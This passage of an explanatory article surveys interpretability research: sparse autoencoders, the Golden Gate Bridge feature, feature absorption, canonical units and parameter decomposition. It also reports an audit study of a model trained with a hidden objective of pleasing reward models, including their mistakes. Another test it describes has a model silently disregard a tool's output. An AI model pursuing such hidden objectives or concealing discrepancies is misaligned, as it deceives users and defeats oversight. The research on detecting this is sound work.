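In all four families of ordinary, or "dense", models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed rose in every family:

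| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study also recalculated the share of neurons kept in the model that Tigges and colleagues had used. They had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but had also kept every neuron in an additional expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same loss.

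Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. If it sends mostly similar tokens to an expert, any neuron there will seem to specialize. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Cammarata had reported similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, because they can have more neurons for the same amount of computation.

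All of this is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, because a computation can combine many neurons that each do something simple. The 90% figure had not yet been tested. The counts are a bigger problem for the tiger example. If the largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons to predict what follows "tiger" about as well as usual, a few familiar features such as speed and danger can't account for much of the computation. Many of the neurons may handle grammar, the surrounding story or the choice of the next word, but there are still too many for a person to read through.

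### One job per neuron is not one direction per dimension

Even if every neuron responded to only one feature, the residual stream would still have superposition. The figures for the largest Gemma 3 model imply that it has about 1.3 million neurons, all writing to a residual stream with only a few thousand coordinates, so their vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. A later neuron that reads one of these vectors also picks up small amounts of others, as in the pentagon. Cammarata's argument is mainly about whether unrelated features share a neuron, and it doesn't explain how later layers distinguish overlapping directions.

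There is also direct evidence that neurons can combine many features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model trained on ordinary text to have interpretable neurons. In one case, 11 of them accounted for at least 95% of the behaviour under study. The researchers then trained a dense layer to imitate one of the model's sparse layers, so they knew in advance which units it had to reproduce. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones.

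This setting is much more realistic than five invented features in a plane. But the dense layer had to copy a layer already divided into sparse units, and a network that learns directly from text may divide its computation differently. The experiment shows that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons in a language model, but not how often this happens in ordinary ones.

Whether researchers need a second network also depends on what they want to do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using existing descriptions and the vectors the neurons add. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did. This kind of search could miss a feature that a model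 spreads over many neurons, which is the kind a sparse autoencoder is supposed to find.

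## Finding a Golden Gate Bridge direction without labels

Researchers needed a list of opposites to find the danger direction and pairs such as king and queen to find the gender direction. Such methods only find features that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder can find directions without these examples. It is a second network, trained on a large collection of activation vectors, that learns a long list of directions called a dictionary. Each activation vector is roughly a sum of only a few of these directions. People name the directions afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

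### From a vector to a few strengths and back

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) use an autoencoder with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

strengthᵢ = ReLU(encoder vectorᵢ · *x* + biasᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from the strengths:

reconstruction = constant vector + (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + …

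The decoder is the equation for the linear representation hypothesis again, with a fixed list of directions. Training adjusts the encoder vectors, the directions and the constants to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (strength₁ × length of direction₁ + strength₂ × length of direction₂ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It includes the lengths of the directions because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

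Here is one vector's trip through a tiny autoencoder with made-up numbers. The activation vectors have two coordinates and the dictionary has three directions of length one: fog (1, 0), ferries (0, 1) and the Golden Gate Bridge (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder vectors are the same as the directions, every bias is −0.25, the constant vector is zero and λ is 0.5. If the activation vector is (−1, −1.75), the encoder gives:

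| Feature | Dot product | After the bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | −1 | −1.25 | 0 |
| Ferries | −1.75 | −2 | 0 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The decoder returns 1.75 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−1.05, −1.4). The squared error is 0.05² + 0.35² = 0.125, the penalty is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875, and the loss is 1.

About 2.19 units of bridge and 0.31 units of fog would reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty would then be 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so training leads to the slightly wrong description with one feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder learn a bridge strength below the one that best fits the vector, a problem researchers call shrinkage. Raising the strength to 2 would halve the squared error, to 0.0625, but the loss would rise to 1.0625.

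In a real autoencoder, the encoder vectors usually differ from the feature directions. The autoencoder learns two vectors for each feature, a probe vector that the encoder uses to read the feature and a representation vector that the decoder uses to compose the activation vector. Garg and colleagues make the same distinction.

The loss doesn't refer to bridges, or to anything the language model does with its activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use a feature's effect on the model's output as an independent check on the name they gave it.

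### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Before Bricken and colleagues settled on sparse autoencoders in 2023, they tried to train language models that wouldn't need them. They limited how many neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case to one. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has a single on–off neuron and four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is active only in A, the model predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three words in the other situations, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is active in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict the next word therefore favours the neuron that mixes two situations, even if they have nothing in common.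 Minimizing squared error, as the autoencoder does, doesn't necessarily favour such neurons.

Better algorithms for learning a dictionary already existed. They search for the best combination of directions for each input separately, somewhat like the decoder from compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues chose the cruder autoencoder partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the language model can't use. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like a layer of the model, so the two should be able to extract similar features.

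"Towards Monosemanticity" studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons. One of the neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one autoencoder with 4,096 features in detail. Some of its features matched easily defined kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The paper leaves open whether a model is really composed of such features or whether they are only a convenient description.

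It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained three dictionaries. Many of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

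| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. Few features seem to be copies of neurons. Of those checked in the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier for raters to interpret than randomly chosen neurons. However, the raters were 2024 language models, and neurons did much better in the 2026 studies.

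### What activates the bridge feature

In the largest dictionary, nearly all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues picked this feature as one of four examples because its meaning was easy to state, so it isn't typical of the millions of others.

To check the feature's specificity (whether the bridge is present when the feature is active), the researchers took roughly 1,000 activations and had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate the text around each one from 0, for text unrelated to the bridge, to 3, for text that the description fits cleanly. The strong activations all matched the description well. The weaker ones matched it less well and included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

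*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post written soon afterwards, argues that the feature's name gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the feature is active, the text isn't about the bridge. Templeton and colleagues are less concerned about weak activations, since the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They suggest that weak activations may occur because the model uses activation strength to represent confidence, because the feature responds weakly to related ideas, or because the autoencoder failed to separate this feature from its neighbours.

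It matters which of these explanations is right because, under the scaling half of Olah's definition, a lower strength should mean less of the same thing. A feature that represents the bridge at full strength and a different landmark at a quarter strength doesn't clearly meet that condition. It might if it actually represents something like "resembles the Golden Gate Bridge", but then the feature is misnamed.

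Sensitivity, meaning whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, is harder to measure because it requires a sample of texts about the bridge that doesn't favour those that activate the feature. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text.

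These results are better evidence than the ratings. The Chinese name, the Greek name and a photograph have no tokens in common, so a feature that responds to all of them can't just be detecting a particular string of letters. The model must have mapped these inputs to a shared direction before the middle layer, and the autoencoder found that direction.

### Turning the feature up

Templeton and colleagues then held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation while Claude wrote its answers. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude, which repeatedly mentioned the bridge in its answers.

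The experiment connects what activates the feature with how the feature affects the model's output. The researchers had named the feature based on texts that activate it. They then changed it in conversations where it was inactive, and the output changed as they would expect from the name. But ten times the feature's maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the direction may have a different effect in an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

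A feature for code errors, from the smallest dictionary, gives more detailed evidence because the researchers both increased and decreased its activation. The feature was active when a program in any of three programming languages misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt", but not when the same misspelling appeared in walking directions written in English. It also responded to errors other than misspellings, such as division by zero. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. After a small change to the prompt, it rewrote the program correctly.

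Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. When a function called "bar" only called a second function, the feature was active on "bar" if the second function added numbers and inactive if it multiplied them. To look for such a direction with a linear probe, a researcher would have had to think of the concept first and then label examples of it.

### How much the reconstruction misses

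The reconstructions of Claude's activations explained at least 65% of their variance, which is the spread of the vectors around their average. Up to about a third of the variance could therefore be unexplained. That would be too much to fit the strongest claim in the equation, that an activation vector is the sum of its features with little left over.

The missing part may consist of more features of the same kind. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary generally has to be larger to contain features for rarer concepts, so even their largest dictionary presumably lacks features for many rare concepts. But the missing part could also include things that aren't sparse sums of directions at all, and the size of the error doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

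Variance is also a poor measure of how much the omission affects the model's predictions. A more direct test is to replace the activations with their reconstructions while the model runs, and measure how much its loss, or error in predicting text, increases. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", which compares this increase with the increase from replacing the activations with zeros. Suppose a model normally has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 with the reconstructions and to 12 with zeros. The reconstructions increase the loss by 0.3, compared with 10 for zeros, so the loss recovered is 97%.

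Replacing activations with zeros damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024)proposes instead measuring how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as badly as the one with the autoencoder inserted. If a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power also has a loss of 2.3, then inserting the autoencoder has in effect undone 99% of the training. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time, at a single layer, usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original computing power. Studying a computation that runs through several layers requires several autoencoders, which may add to the damage.

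The same post explains why a dictionary can miss many of a model's features even when it raises the loss only slightly. The last few tenths of a unit of improvement in loss are the hardest for a language model to achieve, and they may depend on many rare features. A dictionary with only half of the model's features, or a tenth of them, might therefore raise the loss by just a fraction of a unit.

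Leo Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq and called the comparison with zeros misleading, but argued that reconstruction is only half of what makes a good dictionary. The other half is whether people can explain when each feature is active. Neel Nanda also agreed, but warned that converting loss into compute is difficult because the right curve for a given model is hard to find. The "tenth or hundredth" is therefore a rough estimate from 2024.

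### Similar scores from random networks

Gao's second criterion also has a problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with their weights replaced by random numbers. The copies have learned nothing, so their autoencoders can't find learned concepts.

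Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The same model then used the description to judge whether the right tokens had been marked in a set of texts. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. As a control, they replaced each word's embedding in a trained model with new random numbers every time the word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

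The control suggests that the sparsity of ordinary text could explain the result. Any particular word is absent from most sentences. A random network scrambles the vector for "serendipitous", but in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can still find a direction that is active on that word. The description "the word serendipitous" is easy to write and verify, and it gets a high score.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguishes trained models from random networks: how widely each feature's activations are spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random networks, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The scores of trained and random networks also differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference in their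 one-layer model.

A high average score for a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that its features reflect anything the model has learned. The result casts much less doubt on the bridge feature. A random network has not learned that a Greek phrase, a Chinese phrase and a photograph refer to the same bridge, or which functions perform addition, so Heap and colleagues' random networks would be expected to fail the tests that the bridge and addition features pass. But researchers have run such tests on only a small number of hand-picked features, and the automated scores were supposed to cover the millions that nobody has time to examine.

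### Competing with simpler methods

A dictionary that contains the features a model uses ought to help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on one such task, recognizing harmful requests, including kinds that were absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations did very well. A classifier that used the single best dictionary feature couldn't fit even the training examples. One that combined about 20 features worked on the kinds of requests it was trained on but did distinctly worse than the probes on new kinds. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

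*AxBench*, a benchmark from early 2025, used two Gemma models to compare methods for detecting a given concept in text and for steering a model towards it. For detection, some of the best results came from subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, which is nearly the method used to find the danger direction. For steering, asking the model in the prompt to bring up the concept worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

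These results are evidence against the idea that a dictionary would contain one clean feature for each concept people care about. "Harmful request" may not be a single direction in the dictionary, even though a probe can detect it along one. But both comparisons start with a concept that somebody has already named and, for the most part, with labelled examples of it. Someone who has these has little need for a dictionary, and the best argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find concepts nobody knew to look for.

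Anthropic tested this more directly in a 2025 experiment. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective: to do whatever reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) rate highly, including things they rate highly by mistake. The model had learned 52 behaviours of this kind. Four other teams, who knew only that something was wrong, investigated the model and then had to explain the cause of one of the behaviours. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining autoencoder features worked best, though keyword searches worked only for people who knew which words to try.

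The case was easier than a real one might be, because the researchers had put the objective into the model partly through documents that described it, which left clear traces in the data. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that individual neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### Better autoencoders, and what they are good for

Some early problems came from the autoencoder's design. A k-sparse autoencoder, also called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each vector. In the toy example, with *k* = 1 and no biases, the bridge's strength would be 2 instead of 1.75, which would halve the squared error. Heap and colleagues used this type, with *k* = 32, so their criticism of the scores applies to it too. Other designs set strengths below a threshold to zero. Templeton and colleagues had noticed that this can make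 features more specific with little increase in the error.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 include early work on "turn-averaged" autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), Lin and Chanin announced more sparse autoencoders for Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the features of open models.

With a dictionary, researchers can also break a computation into parts and trace how the parts affect one another, which they can't do with a probe for one concept. In an attribution graph, the parts are autoencoder features, and researchers use gradients to estimate how much each one contributed to a particular output.

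*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example from the safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A user told the model to run code to calculate a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The attribution graph contained a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model was still reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, the first more strongly. The model had apparently worked out the sum in advance and used its own result instead of the tool's.

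For this use, the dictionary only needs to contain the features that matter for one answer, and the researchers can then test the explanation by other means. If an important feature is missing, though, the graph will still show a neat explanation made from the features the dictionary does contain.

### Sentences instead of a dictionary

The attribution graph was the second step in that investigation. The idea that the model had worked out the answer in advance came from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It has the same overall structure as a sparse autoencoder, but its intermediate stage is ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written explanation, and a second, shortened copy reconstructs the vector from that explanation. Training rewards both copies for reducing the squared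 error between the original and reconstructed vectors.

That objective doesn't require the text to be readable or even relevant. The researchers therefore first train both copies on a simpler task based on summaries of the preceding text. This training alone explains about 30–40% of the variance, and further training raises that to 60–80%. The result is similar to the figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the models and layers differ, so we can't tell from these figures which method captures more.

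Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want an alternative to sparse autoencoders for several reasons. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. The list has unpredictable gaps, and someone still has to work out what each item means. An explanation in sentences can be much more specific. For example, in early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the explanations kept suggesting that the user's first language was "really" Russian. The researchers then found the cause in the training data, where someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

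The new tool's explanations also often contain false details about the text the model has just processed, such as a quotation that isn't there, although the general theme is usually right. The researchers trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens, and they check important claims with other methods. A sparse autoencoder can't produce a false quotation, but it can leave things out, and people can give its features misleading names.

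Both large company teams that had worked on sparse autoencoders changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved or detecting reasoning that it doesn't write down. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such tools already support monitors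 that Anthropic runs on its models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

As of December 2026, researchers still train feature dictionaries and use them to trace computations and check findings from other tools. Few now expect a dictionary to cover everything a model represents, and Cammarata would study neurons instead.

The newer tool's success is harder to relate to the linear representation hypothesis. The copy that rebuilds the vector is a large nonlinear network, so a good reconstruction doesn't imply that the vector is a sum of feature directions. Yet when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to change what a model did, they still added a direction to its activations. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation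 to be about a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line made it end the second line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

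## Two ways to decompose an elephant

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activation vectors with a single list of directions. Lucius Bushnaq has described an imaginary model for which no single list would be right. The model has directions for a thousand animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, and usually only a few are active at once. These directions all lie in a fifty-dimensional space. The directions for fifty attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same space, so each animal's direction is also a combination of attribute directions.

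The model uses both descriptions. Some of its computations look up facts about elephants or parrots and read the animal directions, while others read the attribute directions. For example, a computation that connects a furry animal in the room with trouble for people who have allergies might read only the fur direction. The size direction might even be used for houses and economies. All 1,050 directions are therefore features of the model, in the sense that some computation reads each of them. But adding up the terms for all of them gives twice the activation vector, because the animal terms alone add up to the whole vector, and so do the attribute terms.

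### Counting a bear twice

Two attributes and two animals are enough to show the problem. Let large be (1, 0), furry (0, 1), bear (0.8, 0.6) and elephant (0.96, −0.28). All four directions have length one. A bear's activation vector then has two correct descriptions:

(0.8, 0.6) = 1 × bear

(0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 × large + 0.6 × furry

Adding the two gives (1.6, 1.2), which is two bears.

Now take one computation that reads "large", perhaps to judge whether an animal fits through a door, and another that reads "bear", to recall that bears like honey. Each reads by taking a dot product with its direction. Their inputs look very different depending on the list:

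| Computation | Inputs in the attribute list | Inputs in the animal list |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "large" | 1 × large | 0.8 × bear + 0.96 × elephant |
| Reads "bear" | 0.8 × large + 0.6 × furry | 1 × bear + 0.6 × elephant |

The door computation has one input in the attribute list, but in the animal list it has an input from every animal, or a thousand in the full model. The honey computation has fifty inputs in the full attribute list, but in the animal list it has one main input, plus some interference from animals whose directions overlap with bear. The overlap of 0.6 between bear and elephant is large only because two dimensions leave so little room to spread the directions out.

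A dictionary could contain all four directions if it split the strength among them, since 0.5 × bear + 0.4 × large + 0.3 × furry also equals (0.8, 0.6). But these strengths don't match the values the computations read, which are 1 for bear and 0.8 for large. The door computation seems to get half its signal from the "large" entry and half from the "bear" entry. Bushnaq considers this the worst outcome, because every computation looks as if it draws on several entries.

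A sparse autoencoder would avoid the mixture, because its penalty for this vector would be 1.4 with the attributes, 1.2 with the mixture and 1 with "bear" alone. But if it had room for an entry for every animal, it would tend to learn entries for the animals and leave out size and furriness, although the model uses both.

Two of the three claims in the linear representation hypothesis hold in this example. Every feature has a single strength, and a weighted sum can recover it, at least approximately. The strongest claim, that the activation vector is the sum of the model's features, fails. The example therefore shows that this claim doesn't follow from the other two, although Bushnaq thinks many researchers assume it does. Bushnaq also guesses that real language models often violate it, since they contain many computations that have no obvious reason to share one list of features. An imaginary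 model can't test this guess.

### A furry elephant and a rabbit

Several readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is only the sum of its attributes, changing the attributes changes the animal. In the two-dimensional example, which is an extreme case, a furry elephant is elephant + furry = (0.96, 0.72), exactly 1.2 × bear. More generally, the critics argued, the model couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. They concluded that the attributes are the real units of this model. A true elephant feature would need a direction of its own, a label that stays the same whatever the elephant looks like. A tiger feature would need the same kind of direction to represent Kripke and Putnam's stripeless tiger as a tiger.

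Bushnaq replied that the model can represent unusual elephants, within limits. In fifty dimensions, the elephant direction typically overlaps with any one attribute by only about 1/√50, or 0.14. Adding a full unit of "furry" therefore changes the elephant reading only from 1 to about 0.86 or 1.14, so computations that store facts about elephants will still respond, as will those that detect fur. "Rabbit" already includes some cuteness, so a "cute rabbit" is a little cuter than "cute" alone, which Bushnaq doesn't find strange.

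The model still can't set all fifty attributes freely while also representing the elephant. Bushnaq accepts this, but points out that fifty dimensions impose a similar limit on features with random directions, because too many active at once would interfere too much to be told apart.

Bushnaq also argued that the example doesn't depend on the missing label. The animals could occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty random ones that serve as labels. Bushnaq expected much the same problem here, but hadn't checked carefully. This version is less convincing, because a single list of features can now describe each animal without counting anything twice. A bear, for example, is its label plus 0.8 of large and 0.6 of furry. The problem returns only if computations read the label together with the usual attributes, which they might well do. As one critic pointed out, training without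 any pink elephants doesn't push a model to separate "elephant" from "grey".

Another objection concerned later training. Suppose someone teaches the model how many points each animal's name scores in Scrabble. New computations might then recognize elephants by the old attributes plus a high score, while older ones still use only the old attributes. Nothing would identify both as being about elephants. Bushnaq answered that directions can shift during training in any model, and that a good tool should show two related features instead of merging them. That standard is sensible, but it means that "the elephant feature" may not refer to a single thing in the model.

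### Entries that split and entries that go missing

Real dictionaries also differ in how specific their entries are, and one entry often splits into several narrower ones as a dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, found that one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three in a larger dictionary.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value is always known. One dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B had an entry for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". This split does little harm, since a researcher can easily recognize both entries and use them together.

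They also found a more serious problem, which they named absorption. In another dictionary, one entry seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where an entry for that specific word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction that a linear probe had found, about a fifth of the cosine for the "starts with S" entry. But the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction.

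Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this small component by switching off the "short" entry and measuring how much the model still favoured S as the first letter. The effect was far larger than for any other entry. After they removed the S component from the entry's direction, switching off the entry had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the word "short" always involves both. Two separate entries would each need a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). The autoencoder therefore learns the combined entry and stops using the general one for that word.

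Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features. When the features were active independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could be active only alongside another, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature stayed off whenever the specific feature was active. Every feature was perfectly linear, so absorption can occur even if the strong form of the hypothesis is true. Absorption is therefore a reason not to rely on sparse autoencoders to test the hypothesis.

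They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Absorption seems likely with animals. Every tiger is an animal, so a dictionary could have an "animal" entry that doesn't activate on tigers.

### Looking for canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dictionary would eventually produce the right list. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones).

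To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones trained on the same model. Some entries reduced the reconstruction error, which shows that the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a 1,536-entry dictionary for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and a 768-entry dictionary had nothing similar. Other entries increased the error because the smaller dictionary already had the same information, so the reconstruction included it twice. These entries helped only when the researchers first removed the similar ones from the smaller dictionary.

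To test whether dictionary entries could be broken down further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary's directions instead of on activations. It described each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four directions from a list of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system had components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model then read descriptions of an entry's components and tried to pick the entry from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

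This experiment comes closest so far to showing that the representation of a tiger is partly "fast" and partly "lethal". But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions, so a typical entry contains much more than its listed components. The rest might include the kind of label that Bushnaq's critics wanted, or just components missing from the short list. The result also doesn't show that the language model itself ever reads "scientist" from its representation of Einstein, because it concerns only directions in a dictionary.

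Leask and colleagues think sparsity makes these compound entries more likely. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six entries and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, and represent each coloured shape with just one. That is sparser, but it is a worse description of a network that handles colour and shape separately. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical list, and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two fairly small language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They are also unsure whether canonical units exist. In Bushnaq's imaginary model, both lists could reasonably be called canonical.

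### Knowing how without a feature

Bushnaq still assumes that a model's computations read features of some kind. In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's interpretability team questioned whether they always do. Smith accepted that networks represent some features as directions, but challenged the stronger view that the whole computation works on such directions and that each has a meaning people can understand. If that view were right, a long enough catalogue of features would fully describe a model.

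Smith's main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess player probably has some inner picture of the board. But if we say the player finds a legal move by consulting that picture, we still have to explain how they find a legal move in the picture. The explanation must end in a process that produces the right moves without consulting a further representation. A network might likewise move knights correctly through many small rules of thumb spread over its weights, without having a feature for how knights move.

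AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a clearer case. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations. When the search finds better positions after one move than after another, the program explicitly represents its choice of move but may not represent the reason for it anywhere. Smith also mentions bacteria, which act as if they aimed to reproduce but have no representation of that aim. This matters for proposals to make a model safe by listing its features and checking for dangerous ones, such as deception, because a model could behave deceptively without having a deception feature.

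People wrote AlphaZero's search as a separate program, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but is weak evidence about how much language models depend on it.

One reader replied that existing methods can't distinguish a network without linear features from one whose linear features people can't understand. Smith thought a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the linear picture, such as a feature that needs more than one dimension, would count as evidence against it. Another reader suggested that ordinary layers of neurons already qualify because they are nonlinear, but the hypothesis is about how a network stores features, and it allows nonlinear steps in computing them.

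That reply also limits Smith's argument. If a network's knowledge of how knights move is spread over its weights, it isn't stored in the activations, and a hypothesis about how activations store things can still be true. The argument is much stronger against the hope that a list of features would explain the network's behaviour. Finding an "Arabic" feature, to use one of Smith's examples, doesn't tell us whether the model recognizes the language by its alphabet or its grammar.

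Another reply was that when a network has to make a yes-or-no decision about something it also combines with other things, there should be a direction perpendicular to the boundary between yes and no. Smith thought such arguments had some force, but that the question was empirical and the best evidence for directions was the number of them that researchers had found. Smith later wished the essay had been more confident. By then, Smith was less opposed to a version of the strong view that drops the requirement of human meaning, but was still sceptical of it.

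### Splitting the weights instead

As a remedy, Bushnaq proposed first splitting the network's weights into simple computations, then inferring its features from the directions these computations read and write. This approach is called parameter decomposition.

A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Its simplest possible piece takes the dot product of the input with one direction, which it reads, and multiplies another direction, which it writes, by the result. Suppose a layer in the toy model consists of two such pieces, one that reads "furry" and writes "allergies" and one that reads "bear" and writes "honey". If allergies and honey are the two output coordinates, a bear gives (0.6, 1). Each piece reads the whole activation vector, so we don't have to divide the vector between animals and attributes, and we avoid the double counting.

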